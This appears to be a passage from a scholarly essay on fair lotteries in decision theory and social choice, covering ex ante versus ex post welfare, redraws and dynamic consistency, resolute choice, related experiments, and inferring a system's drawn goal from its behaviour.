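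Epstein and Segal combine mixture symmetry with their randomization preference, continuity and respect for unanimity. They prove that society then has to rank options by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, one that increases with each person's utility and favours mixtures. For two people with positive utilities U₁ and U₂, one family of such functions is

W = k(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂

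where k is at least 0 and less than 1. If we let an unfinished project count as 0, a direct award scores k and a fair draw scores (k + 1)/2, which is always higher. As k approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of a plain sum. At k = 0 it is the ranking by the product, which is also the ranking by the geometric mean.

Mixture symmetry can't be extended even to three options without losing the value of the draw. Suppose the extended rule required society to be indifferent when two of three equally good options, p and q, swap probabilities and the third, r, keeps its own. If r is the same option as q, a draw with probabilities 1/2 for p, 0 for q and 1/2 for r is a fair toss between p and q. Swapping the first two probabilities gives q for certain, so the toss would be worth no more than awarding q directly.

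Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, keep independence but limit where it applies. Like Ma and Safra, they use an impartial observer who doesn't know who she will be. When she imagines being Ana, she adopts Ana's preferences. Each person satisfies independence for real gambles over outcomes, and the observer satisfies it for the imaginary gamble over identities. Harsanyi's version also covers mixtures that change both gambles at once, and Grant and colleagues drop that requirement. As long as no available gamble is worse than another for everyone, the observer's score has the form

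V = z₁φ₁(E[u₁]) + … + zₙφₙ(E[uₙ])

where zᵢ is her imaginary chance of being person i and each φᵢ is an increasing function. If the φᵢ are concave, meaning that they flatten as expected utility rises, the observer prefers real chances to imaginary ones, and she can favour the toss. With equal chances of being Ana or Ben and a square root for φ, the fair draw scores about 0.71 and a direct award 0.5.

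Bradley and Stefánsson also used a square root to give chances diminishing value, but their curve described how Ana and Ben valued their own chances. Here the curve describes how the observer values those chances, so Ana and Ben can remain expected-utility agents. The observer can also use a different curve for each person. If Ana is more comfortable with risk than Ben, the observer can prefer to face a given risk as Ana rather than as Ben.

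A third proposal, geometric rationality, drops independence and puts a formula in its place instead of a weaker axiom. An agent is geometrically rational if some set of utility functions, with values between 0 and 1, and some probability distribution over them represent its preferences in the following way. The agent finds a gamble M at least as good as L exactly when

E_M[u₁]^w₁ × … × E_M[uₙ]^wₙ ≥ E_L[u₁]^w₁ × … × E_L[uₙ]^wₙ

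where wᵢ is the probability of uᵢ. The formula averages over outcomes in the ordinary way and over utility functions geometrically. If one utility function has all the probability, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility agent.

When every expected utility is positive, the logarithm of this product is Grant and colleagues' formula with a logarithm for each φᵢ. With two people and equal weights, the product also ranks options the same way as Epstein and Segal's product. Unequal weights break mixture symmetry. If Ana's weight is 0.75, a direct award to either person scores 0, but a draw that gives Ana a 75% chance scores 0.57 and one that gives Ben a 75% chance scores 0.33.

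### The odds that a weighted product selects

A weighted sum of utilities left the odds of the draw unexplained. A weighted product can explain them.

Let vᵢ be the expected utility that person i gets from their own dictator policy, and suppose they get nothing from anyone else's. Under a goal lottery, person i then expects λᵢvᵢ. The logarithm of the weighted product is

w₁ ln λ₁ + … + wₙ ln λₙ + (w₁ ln v₁ + … + wₙ ln vₙ)

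The part in brackets doesn't depend on the odds. Moving a tiny probability ε from person j to person i changes the rest by about

ε(wᵢ/λᵢ − wⱼ/λⱼ)

At the best odds no such move can help, so wᵢ/λᵢ must be the same for everyone. The weights and the probabilities both add up to 1, so this ratio is 1, and

λᵢ = wᵢ

The best probability for each goal is its weight. Since the logarithm is concave, no other odds do as well.

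Because the vᵢ have dropped out, the best odds don't depend on how likely each project is to succeed. If Ana's project succeeds with probability 0.9 and Ben's with probability 0.6, then with equal weights, the best draw is still fair, and Ana expects 0.45 and Ben 0.30. Maximizing the ex ante minimum would instead give Ana a 40% chance of control and Ben 60%, so each would expect 0.36. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten would change the odds under the minimum but not under the product.

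Her zero point does matter to the product. Suppose Ana can use some of Ben's data, so his run is worth 0.2 to her, while hers is worth nothing to him. If both projects are certain to succeed and Ana gets control with probability λ, she expects 0.2 + 0.8λ and Ben expects 1 − λ. With equal weights, their product is highest when λ is 0.375, so Ana gets worse odds than Ben because she loses less if she loses the draw.

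The derivation also assumes that the only options are the dictator policies and lotteries among them. Suppose another policy gives the stakeholders utilities u₁ to uₙ. Giving it a small share of the lottery, and reducing the other shares in proportion, changes the logarithm of the score at the rate

u₁/v₁ + … + uₙ/vₙ − 1

If this is positive for any available policy, the goal lottery is no longer best. When both projects are certain to succeed, a joint project worth the same to Ana and Ben makes it positive if the project is worth more than 1/2 to each. This is the same threshold above which no weighted sum could explain the lottery.

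At 0.6 and equal weights, the joint project gives a product of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the fair draw. A designer who maximized the weighted product would therefore choose the joint project over the draw.

With weights of 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, the best plan still involves chance. It follows Ana's policy with probability 0.75 and otherwise carries out the joint project, so it never follows Ben's policy. Ana expects 0.9, the same as from a goal lottery with 90–10 odds, and Ben expects 0.15 instead of 0.1.

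### A fairness condition that independence excludes

The ex ante formulas all violate independence, whatever W is. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove this from a very weak fairness condition. They consider someone who ranks payments to herself and to one other person. If her choice is certain to take effect, she might prefer 8 for herself and 5 for the other person to 7 each. But if a fair coin decides whether her choice takes effect, and otherwise she gets 1,000 and the other person gets nothing, she might prefer 7 each.

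Their condition requires only one such reversal. There must be some sacrifice that she would not make when the outcomes are certain, but would make on one side of a coin toss whose other side is good for her and bad for the other person. Independence rules out every such reversal because the other side of the coin is the same whichever option she picks, so no preferences can satisfy both Independence and their condition.

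The condition doesn't specify which divisions are fair. The proof uses independence only for fair coins, so it also covers theories that distort probabilities but leave 0, 1/2 and 1 unchanged. Fudenberg and Levine apply the result to five leading models of fairness from experimental economics. In the best known, by Fehr and Schmidt, people dislike having less than others and, to a lesser degree, having more. Extending any of the five to gambles by taking expected utility produces preferences that violate the condition.

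A modeller could instead apply the same functions to people's expected payments. Such preferences can meet the condition, but they lack what Fudenberg and Levine call ex post fairness, which requires that, for at least some payments, people prefer a gamble in which they win or lose together to one in which one wins when the other loses.

A second theorem shows that this conflict is more general. Suppose that Ben's project finishes if a coin lands heads, and a director who likes shared fortunes wants Ana's to finish on heads too. If the director's ranking of Ana's prospects doesn't depend on Ben's, she must also want Ana's project to finish on heads when Ben's finishes on tails. But she would then be choosing opposite fortunes over having both projects finish on tails, which contradicts her preference for shared fortunes unless she cares which side of the coin is which.

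### Fleurbaey's case for judging results

Fleurbaey rejects the claim that the draw is better than a direct award. He asks us to imagine a device that selects a winner and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial evaluator who reads "Ana" should value the device as much as a direct award to Ana, and she should value it the same if she reads "Ben". Since the name makes no difference, hiding it should make no difference. A coin is like a device with a hidden name, because the way someone throws it already determines how it will land. He adds that a truly random device would make no practical difference, since the evaluator still knows that one person will win and the other will lose.

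An omniscient evaluator would know who wins the lottery, so she would be judging an unequal result with no uncertainty. Fleurbaey argues that ordinary evaluators should adopt her judgment whenever they can work out what it would be. They can do so here because impartiality makes the winner's identity irrelevant. If a lottery's possible results differ only in who wins, the lottery is therefore exactly as good as any one of them, whatever the odds.

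The argument depends on treating a chance as mere ignorance of the result. A defender of the toss can accept that an omniscient evaluator would see no chance for the loser and still hold that Ana and Ben, who don't know the result, have equal claims to a chance. The evaluator's impartiality between two winners doesn't show whether those claims matter.

The ex post minimum ranks a fair draw between Ana and Ben lower still, no higher than leaving the instrument switched off. Fleurbaey also describes a variant that breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person. It ranks the draw above leaving the instrument off, but no higher than a direct award.

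Fleurbaey's objection to the ex ante approach is stronger than his reply to Diamond. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he imagines a change in the climate that will help either the high or the low latitudes and harm the other. Either way, well-being will be much worse distributed than without the change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante formula rates the change as harmless, even though it rates each possible result as a serious loss. The draw and the joint project worth 0.4 present the same problem, and a director who uses an ex ante formula has to accept it.

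Ex post formulas can also go wrong where there is no inequality. Suppose a director adds up the square roots of the utilities in each result. The shared gamble gives an average square root of 0.5 per person, compared with 0.63 for the joint project worth 0.4. She would therefore refuse a gamble that both people want and that always treats them equally. Fleurbaey's remedy is to convert each result into its equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and to average those levels:

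E[φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n)]

With φ as the square root, the shared gamble scores 0.5 and the joint project 0.4, which matches both people's preferences. The result in which Ana gets everything has an equivalent of 0.25, and so does the fair draw. The formula therefore ranks any joint project worth more than 0.25 to each person above the draw, even though Ana and Ben would both choose the draw if the project were worth less than 0.5. Fleurbaey accepts this consequence, arguing that people's expectations are a poor guide when the evaluator already knows that one of them will be disappointed.

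Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, compare this formula with their ex ante one. With at least three people and some mild conditions on preferences, only the utilitarian sum fits both. An obvious compromise is to average an ex ante score and an ex post score, and Fudenberg and Levine show that such a mixture can have both kinds of fairness. If the two scores have equal weight and W is the minimum, a direct award scores 0, the draw 0.25 and the shared gamble 0.5, which is the intuitive ranking.

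Fleurbaey objects that a mixture inherits the faults of both parts, and the example supports this. The draw scores 0.25, so it ranks above a joint project worth 0.2 to each person, even though both of the draw's possible results score below that project. The draw also ranks below a joint project worth 0.4 to each, although Ana and Ben both prefer the draw.

Fleurbaey thinks the widespread concern for fair chances may have some basis. Someone who expects an even chance may live better until the result is known, and an ex post formula can count that period as part of her life. If the hope is worth 0.1 to the eventual loser, the fair draw scores at least 0.1 under the ex post minimum, while a direct award scores 0. This account favors a later draw because the hope lasts longer, so it gives a designer no reason to hold the draw at the start of an episode, as a goal lottery does.

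### Choosing a location by lot

The best procedure can differ between the two objectives. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study how to place one facility when each person's cost is their distance from it and people may lie about where they are. They measure a procedure by its approximation ratio, the worst-case ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost. The ex ante cost is the highest expected cost for any one person. The ex post cost is the expected cost for whoever ends up farthest away.

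Suppose one person is at −1 on a line and another is at 1. A building at the midpoint is 1 away from each of them, but choosing the midpoint gives them a reason to lie. If the second person claims to be at 3, the midpoint of the reported locations moves to 1, where she actually is. Picking one of the two people by a fair draw and building at that person's location removes that reason. Each person's expected distance is then 1, so the draw has an ex ante ratio of 1, the best possible. But one person always ends up 2 away, so its ex post ratio is 2.

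Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that, for any number of people on a line, a fair toss between the leftmost and rightmost reported locations is truthful in expectation and has an ex ante ratio of 1. The best truthful procedure by the ex post measure chooses each end a quarter of the time and the midpoint half the time, and has a ratio of 1.5. In the two-person case, this procedure also gives each person an expected distance of 1 from the chosen location, so it ties with the toss on the ex ante objective but does better on the ex post one.

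A coin toss between the two ends differs from a random draw among people once several of them share a location. With two people at −1 and one at 1, the draw would put the facility at −1 two-thirds of the time, and the person at 1 would have an expected distance of 4/3 from it. The toss keeps everyone's expected distance at 1. A designer who used the ex ante minimum for a goal lottery would likewise give two opposed goals equal odds, however many people held each one.

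In the plane, the best ratios on the two measures still differ, but the size of the gap is unknown. Barak and Talgam-Cohen give a truthful procedure with an ex ante ratio of at most 1.598 and prove that no truthful procedure has an ex post ratio below about 1.605. As the number of dimensions grows, the best possible ratio approaches 2 on both measures. Always building at the location of one person chosen in advance already achieves a ratio of 2.

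## After the draw: keep the goal or draw again

A director who prefers a coin toss to awarding the slots outright must decide, once the coin lands, whether to keep the result or toss again. Suppose it lands for Ana. Nobody has used the slots yet, the director still has the coin, and she still prefers a fair toss to giving Ana the slots. If she acts on that preference, she will toss again.

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) illustrates the problem with a mother who has two children and one indivisible treat. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. In the version in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), the daughter wins the toss. Her brother then points out that, by their mother's own preferences, she would do better to toss again. The mother refuses, telling him that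 he had his chance.

Most people would probably side with the mother. Explaining why she is right is harder, because her son has described her preference correctly.

### What a redraw costs

A redraw means running the lottery again after someone has seen the result. How it affects Ana and Ben depends on when the director allows it.

| Rule | Ana's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|
| No redraw | 1/2 | 1/2 |
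| One redraw, only if Ana wins | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Up to two redraws, only while Ana keeps winning | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| One redraw, whoever wins | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the director redraws only when Ana wins, Ana has to win twice, so her chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the director gives in to Ben's complaints only half the time, her chance is still only 3/8. If the director redraws once whatever the result, the chances stay equal, but the first toss has no effect. A director who redraws after every toss never books the instrument.

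If each redraw also lowers the value of the winner's project, the director can lose nearly all of that value. Suppose a director multiplies Ana's expected utility by Ben's, and each redraw lowers the project's value by 0.02. After the first toss, booking the winner scores 0, because the loser gets nothing. A new toss scores 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, so she redraws. Similar comparisons lead her to keep redrawing until the 49th redraw, when the project is worth only 0.02. Ana's and Ben's expected utilities each fall from 0.5 before the first toss to 0.01 before the last.

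A weaker preference for equal chances doesn't help much. In Epstein and Segal's family of formulas, a director with k = 0.5 scores a direct award at 0.5 and a free toss at 0.75. She still redraws 45 times before stopping, by which point the project is worth 0.10.

Dekel, Safra and Segal point out in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (1991) that the dilemma seems even worse when one result is better than the other. Suppose Ben's project would succeed with probability 0.98 and Ana's with certainty, and the director still prefers the toss to booking Ana. If the toss picks Ben, she can raise the chance of success by booking Ana instead, without a second toss. But a director who always did this would never book Ben, so the toss would give him no chance.

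### How the preference defeats its own plan

A plan fixes a choice for every situation the agent might reach. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it chose at the start whenever it has to act. Bradley and Stefánsson identify two assumptions that turn the director's preference into a failure of dynamic consistency. The first, consequentialism, lets a choice in a decision tree depend only on what can still happen, not on what might have happened. The second, reduction, is familiar from multi-stage gambles and requires the agent to judge a plan only by its final results and their probabilities.

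The argument runs as follows:

1. The director strictly prefers a fair toss to booking either person directly.
2. By reduction, she prefers the plan "toss the coin, then book the winner" to either direct booking, because the plan gives Ana and Ben the same chances as the toss in line 1.
3. The coin lands for Ana, and the director can now book Ana or toss again.
4. By consequentialism, she must choose as she would if no toss had taken place.
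5. By line 1, she tosses again and abandons her plan.

The director uses the same ranking throughout. By that ranking, she should first adopt the plan and then drop it, so the argument doesn't depend on weak will or a change of mind.

A similar argument covers every violation of independence. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, credit it to the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles, L and M. In a second situation, a power cut stops all work with probability 0.3, and otherwise she faces the same choice. Consequentialism requires her to choose the same gamble in both situations. Suppose her choice in the second situation also has to match her ranking of the overall gambles. If N is the result of the power cut, she then prefers 0.7L + 0.3N to 0.7M + 0.3N exactly when she prefers L to M, which is what independence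 requires. An agent who rejects independence must therefore give up consequentialism, reduction or dynamic consistency.

According to Gul and Lantto, Machina replied that consequentialism is a form of independence applied to choices over time, so an agent who rejects one has no reason to accept the other. Gul and Lantto find this reply compelling and look for a weaker rule that it might not defeat. Under their weak consequentialism, if the agent's best option at the start is still available later and no new options have appeared, choosing it must still be acceptable. The mother breaks even this rule. She wanted a fair toss at the start but refuses one after her daughter wins, although it is still available.

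The director's preference also conflicts with dynamic programming, a standard method for solving decision trees. The method works backwards from the last choices and finds the best action at each one separately. For the director, the plans "Ana on heads, Ben on tails" and "Ben on heads, Ana on tails" are tied for best. If she could judge each branch separately, she could combine the first half of one plan with the second half of the other. The result, "Ana on heads, Ana on tails", would then have to be just as good, even though it gives Ana the slots however the coin lands.

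Gul and Lantto prove that, for consistent agents choosing among gambles over money, both weak consequentialism and this use of dynamic programming are equivalent to betweenness. Betweenness requires any mixture of two equally good gambles to be exactly as good as either of them, which the director denies. Gul and Lantto treat the mother as a special case, suggesting that her preference comes from fairness in handing out something indivisible and may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The director's problem is this special case, so she can't use that exemption to answer the argument.

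### Binding the choice or foreseeing it

The director could prevent a second toss by having the booking software control the coin and giving up her right to change the result. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that organizations often provide this kind of commitment for their members. When a team allocates attractive tasks by a fair process, for example, contracts can keep people in the team even if they get an unattractive one.

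A goal lottery also commits the director to the result, because it passes control to a policy that doesn't share her preference for a toss. Once the draw picks Ana, a redraw would lower the expected utility of Ana's policy from 1 to 1/2, so that policy books both slots. It might have a reason to disable the next episode's draw, but it has none to repeat this one. An agent that reapplied the product formula before each action would toss again.

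But locking the result doesn't answer the argument. If the director would be right to toss again, the lock only prevents her from doing what she should. She still needs a reason to think the first result should stand.

A director who can't bind herself can at least predict what she will do. Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it treats its own later choices as facts to plan around. In the earlier case with a third applicant, Carl, the director preferred a toss between Ben and Carl to a slightly better direct award to Ana. If she foresees that she will go back on the result however the toss lands, she awards Ana the slots directly and avoids the 0.02 loss from the toss.

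Foresight is more useful when the rules allow a redraw only if Ana wins. If the director knows she will use the redraw, she can still give Ana and Ben equal chances by naming Ana the provisional winner and making the redraw the only toss.

Bradley and Stefánsson think a theory is too pessimistic if it implies that the director can never keep to the result of a coin toss. People often toss coins to treat each other fairly, even though someone could always ask for another toss.

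Giving up reduction would let the director keep to her plan, but it would remove her reason to toss. Dekel and colleagues study agents who evaluate a gamble in stages, replacing each second-stage gamble with a sure amount that is exactly as good. Such agents are dynamically consistent if they see their own choice as the first stage. But when the director evaluates the toss this way, she values each result first and finds them equally good, so the toss between them is worth no more than either one.

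### Standing by the result

Resolute choice, the philosopher Edward McClennen's term, means carrying out the plan adopted at the start, even where a fresh evaluation would favour something else. The mother chooses resolutely. Machina defends this, in a passage Gul and Lantto quote, by arguing that a risk the agent has already borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. The son has used up his chance at the treat, much as his sister will soon use up the treat itself.

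The mother can also follow an exact rule. According to Dekel and colleagues, Machina derives the agent's later preferences from her earlier ones by conditioning on the risk she has borne. So after the coin lands for Ana, the director still counts the other branch, with its original probability of 1/2 and its original result, a booking for Ben. The table applies this rule to the product of Ana's and Ben's chances.

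| Choice after the coin lands for Ana | Chances of Ana and Ben from now on | Product | Chances of Ana and Ben from the start | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book Ana | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Toss again | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 3/16 |

Tossing again is better if the director evaluates her options afresh after the draw, but booking Ana is better if she evaluates them from the start. The resolute director also refuses to pay for redraws, so nobody can take all her money by charging her repeated fees.

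Trautmann and Wakker regard fairness as a convincing application of resolute choice, and describe a game that requires it. A random device proposes how to divide a pie between a responder and a passive player, offering the responder all of it or none of it with equal probability. If she rejects the offer, both players get nothing. A responder offered nothing gains nothing by accepting, and she may reject the offer as unfair if she looks only at the result. If she judges the whole process, she accepts, because she had an equal chance of getting the whole pie.

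A resolute agent still has to decide when the plan started. Harsanyi thought everyone had already had an equal chance of being anyone, so he could have told Ben "you had your chance" before the director tossed any coin. The director can accept the mother's reply but reject Harsanyi's only if real chances count for more than imaginary ones.

### Chances as lasting benefits

Resolute choice can look like stubbornness if the agent has no reason to follow the original plan now. Bradley and Stefánsson find a reason in the value of chances themselves. When the director tosses a coin between Ben and Carl, both benefit from having a chance. The loser keeps part of that benefit after the toss, but the director destroys it if she then gives the slots to Ana.

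By keeping to the result, the director makes it true that the toss gave Ben and Carl each a chance. This doesn't require changing the past. If she was always going to choose Ana, neither of them ever had a chance, whatever the coin did. She can predict that she will see this reason for keeping to the result after the toss, so even a sophisticated director can choose the toss and expect to follow it through. Bradley and Stefánsson connect this view with what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

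The same reasoning explains why the mother shouldn't toss again. A second toss would leave her daughter with an overall chance of 1/4 and her son with 3/4. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a compatible explanation, that the treat belongs to the daughter once she has won it. On this view, a redraw would be wrong even if it left the overall chances equal, because it would take the treat from its owner.

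If outcomes are only lists of finished projects, this solution violates consequentialism, because the director's choice depends on a chance she gave someone earlier. Including those chances in the outcomes would formally satisfy consequentialism, though Bradley and Stefánsson concede that this may go against its spirit.

They don't recommend resolute choice for every violation of independence. In Ellsberg's urn, a bettor knows the number of red balls but not how the rest are split between black and green. Many people who would rather bet on red than on black would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", again choosing the known chance. Suppose the bettor learns that the ball isn't green before she chooses between red and black. Both pairs of bets now offer the same options, so by consequentialism she must choose the same way in both. She therefore breaks one of the plans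 she originally preferred.

Sticking to both plans would make little sense here. After the bettor learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of red could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, so she no longer has the known chance that attracted her. Unlike Carl, she has received no lasting benefit that a change of plan would destroy. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore keep consequentialism in this case and give up reduction. The bettor should foresee receiving the information and may value a plan that includes it differently from a single bet with the same final results.

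They treat Allais's pattern the same way. In the version with small sums, the agent's choice has a 34% chance of taking effect. If she chooses before she knows whether it will, she may prefer the gamble on £2,500. If she chooses after learning that it will, she can have £2,400 for certain. On Bradley and Stefánsson's account, someone who wants to avoid risk or regret should plan from the start to take the certain sum if she chooses afterwards, and reduction fails because the timing of the choice matters to her.

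### A couple who might move to California

Fairness can also conflict with a fresh evaluation when nobody has tossed a coin. One defence of geometric rationality, the theory that multiplies expected utilities, gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would much prefer California to either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob does so well in the 80% of cases where it does.

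The example gives no utilities, but the following ones fit it. The last column multiplies the two expected utilities.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Atlanta | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| California (utility 1 to Bob, 0.2 to Alice) if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.184 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.218 |

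The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta. But when each option also carries an 80% chance of California, they prefer a 20% chance of Atlanta to a 20% chance of Boston, which violates the independence axiom.

A critic might argue that the couple can be exploited. Suppose the offer doesn't come, and someone invites them to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they applied their ranking of the two cities afresh, they would pay to abandon their own plan. The defence is that they wouldn't pay, because they still give weight to the possibility in which Bob got his job, and so are content with Atlanta. Some decision theorists call such agents updateless, because these agents choose the policy that looked best before they learned how things turned out.

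The defence goes further than the mother's reply because it also covers cases where the couple never made a plan. If the job had seemed certain and then fallen through, they might never have discussed Boston and Atlanta. They could still ask which policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it earlier, and follow it. This protects them from exploitation, but Alice and Bob could easily disagree about which policy they would have chosen.

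One objection is that a single utility function can explain the couple's choices if it follows Bob's preferences after a job offer and Alice's otherwise. This is a draw-dependent utility function, with the job offer as the draw. Under it, the couple are expected-utility agents and no longer need to consider what might have happened.

However, the function fits only for certain odds. With the utilities in the table, the couple should choose Atlanta as their fallback if the chance of an offer is above 1/12 and Boston if it is below. A function that always followed Alice's preferences after a rejection would choose Atlanta even if Bob had never had a realistic chance of the job. To match the couple's idea of fairness, the function would have to depend on the probability of the offer, which would bring back the problem of describing outcomes by exact chances. The function would also give the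 couple an incentive to influence whether the offer came, for the same reasons an agent might rig a draw.

Another objection is that Bob could compensate Alice. If the offer didn't come, they could move to Boston, and he could give her enough to leave both better off than in Atlanta. The example's defender accepts this when people can transfer utility at a fixed rate. The couple should then maximize the total and compensate each other afterwards. But the example was deliberately set up around a large decision, for which full compensation may be impossible. Whether the objection applies to Ana and Ben also depends on what they can trade. If Ana could give Ben something as valuable to him as the instrument, the director could award her the slots without leaving Ben with nothing.

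### What people do after the draw

In 2010, Trautmann and Wakker predicted that many people would judge a draw by its process beforehand and by its outcome afterwards, but they knew of no study that had explicitly looked for such reversals. Andreoni and colleagues later did so in experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego.

The participants divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. Each task had 20 tickets. A computer had already allocated ten, and the participant allocated the other ten. The family that held the winning ticket received a $10 donation. Participants saw photographs of a group of similar families but didn't know which two were in the task, so they had little reason to favor either one.

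Suppose that the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A. A participant who wants equal chances gives all ten of hers to family B. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, but not which one, and can change her allocation. If she now gives five tickets to each family, family A's overall chance becomes

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

because family A wins whenever the winning ticket is one of the computer's, and half the time when it is one of hers. Family B has to succeed twice, like Ana when the director allows a redraw only after she wins. If the computer had split its tickets eight to two, the same change would have raised family A's chance from 50% to 65%.

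Most participants changed their allocations when the experimenters unexpectedly let them. In a group of 71 who had previously made decisions only before the draw, 79% of participants changed at least one allocation, and 68% of all allocations were changed. About seven in ten of the changes were to an even split. Across four groups, the most common pattern, in 44% of cases, was to equalize the families' overall chances first and then switch to an even split. In another 17% of cases, participants equalized the overall chances and kept that allocation, as a resolute agent would.

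Participants still showed this pattern once they had experience with decisions made after the draw. Most also did not seem indifferent. In a separate test of first allocations, the experimenters offered to raise the prize by $5 if the participant gave all her tickets to the family she had favored less. Participants refused in 47% of cases.

Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations. Participants might be consequentialists who care about equal chances but can't keep to their plans. Or they might follow a simple moral rule, such as "when luck has created unequal claims, make things equal", and apply it to each new decision. A consequentialist who foresaw that she would abandon her plan would want to prevent it, whereas someone who followed the rule would want to remain free to apply it.

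To compare these explanations, the experimenters gave 72 participants some experience of changing their allocations and then let them choose whether to keep that option. Participants chose to commit to their first allocation in 40.6% of cases and to keep the option in 30.2%. In the other 29.2%, they said they didn't care.

These totals don't show which participants wanted to commit, so they support the first explanation less than they seem to. Participants who had twice switched from equal overall chances to an even split chose flexibility more than half the time and commitment only 17% of the time. Those who had never changed an allocation chose commitment more than 65% of the time. They had no reversals to prevent, and Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of them just wanted to avoid entering the same allocation twice. When participants deliberately kept the option to change, they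 used it 85% of the time.

Another 46 participants had to give instructions in advance for what should happen if the winning ticket was one of theirs. A consequentialist who wanted equal overall chances would have repeated her first allocation. Only 16% of the instructions kept the overall chances equal, while 57% called for an even split. Participants therefore planned the same changes that others made after learning about the winning ticket.

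Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude was a stable preference for applying a naive moral rule. In a questionnaire, nearly all the participants who had switched said they were trying to equalize the chances both times, and some described their reasoning as the same as before. None mentioned a tension between the two choices. These participants may have been following a different rule from Diamond's, or they may have failed to work out the overall chances. Andreoni and colleagues do not try to distinguish these explanations in their main experiments, although they found similar results in a simpler task about dividing a prize.

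An earlier experiment, published in 2016, tested people who had a stake in the result. It paired 202 participants and used a random draw to propose that one person in each pair receive €9 and the other €1. They received these amounts if both accepted, and €2 each if either refused. Before the draw, each person could expect €5 on average if both were going to accept either proposal, but the person then offered €1 could get €2 by refusing.

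Some participants decided before the draw and others after it. The draw had even odds in some pairs and unknown odds in others. Across both versions, 42% of those who decided before the draw accepted the bad proposal, compared with 27% of those who decided after it, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). When those who had decided beforehand were allowed to reconsider, about one in five changed their decision. Under even odds, five of the nine people who had accepted the bad proposal and then drew it changed their minds.

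Andreoni and colleagues point out that fairness may not explain these changes. Before the draw, each participant could accept a bad proposal in the hope that the other would do the same, but after the draw this exchange was no longer possible. The loser could also find self-serving reasons to refuse, or change her mind about what the other person would do. The Kenyan task avoids these problems because participants had no money at stake in how they divided the tickets.

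Similar reversals occur where fairness plays no part. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked 157 people to bet on the color of a card drawn from a bag of 200. Participants knew that 66 cards were red, but not how many of the rest were blue or yellow. Each color had as many odd-numbered cards as even-numbered ones, so participants could have a known 67 in 200 chance of winning by betting on blue if the card was odd and yellow if it was even. Like a coin toss between Ana and Ben, this combination removed an uncertainty that each bet had by itself. Once participants learned whether the number was odd or even, their chance of winning was unknown again. About a third of participants were averse to unknown odds, and this group violated dynamic consistency about twice as often as consequentialism.

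None of these experiments can show which rule a rational agent should give up. Reversing may be a mistake even if it is common, and the participants who stood by their first allocation may have had good reasons or may not have wanted to think about it again. But many participants endorsed the change in instructions they gave before they knew anything about the winning ticket, which makes it hard to dismiss every reversal as an impulsive lapse.

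Whether their plans were mistaken depends on what they meant by equal chances. If they wanted each family to have the same overall chance, a plan that gave one family 75% failed by their own standard. If they wanted to divide equally whatever was still undecided at each step, they succeeded, but they weren't defending the kind of fair draw Diamond had in mind. Showing them the overall chances and letting them choose again would help show which they meant. Meanwhile, a director who wants Ana and Ben to have equal chances should settle the rules on redraws before the toss, since people who approve of the toss beforehand may still support Ben when he asks for another.

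## Predicting a system before and after its goal is drawn

Before the draw, an observer can use only the lottery's odds to predict what the system will do. After the draw, the goal stays the same for the whole episode unless someone redraws. An observer who doesn't know the result can therefore work it out from the system's actions, since each one can give her more evidence about the goal.

### Learning the goal from behavior

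Suppose an episode includes many small decisions besides the two slots, such as which sample to prepare first, and Ana and Ben want opposite things each time. The observer knows both goals, that the draw is fair, and that the system makes mistakes. Whichever goal it has drawn, the system makes the choice that suits that goal 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other.

A choice that suits Ana has a probability of 0.9 under her goal and 0.1 under Ben's. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds on Ana's goal by 9. Three such choices turn even odds into 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A choice that suits Ben divides the odds by 9, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Eleven choices that suit Ana and eight that suit Ben give the same odds as three that suit Ana and none that suit Ben.

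The odds of the draw matter too. If Ana's goal had only a 1% chance in the lottery, three choices in her favor would raise its probability to 88%.

### What it costs not to know the draw

Forecasters often score a prediction by its logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. The loss is near zero when a forecaster was confident and correct, and large when the outcome was a surprise. Because probabilities multiply along a run, the losses add up to −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole run.

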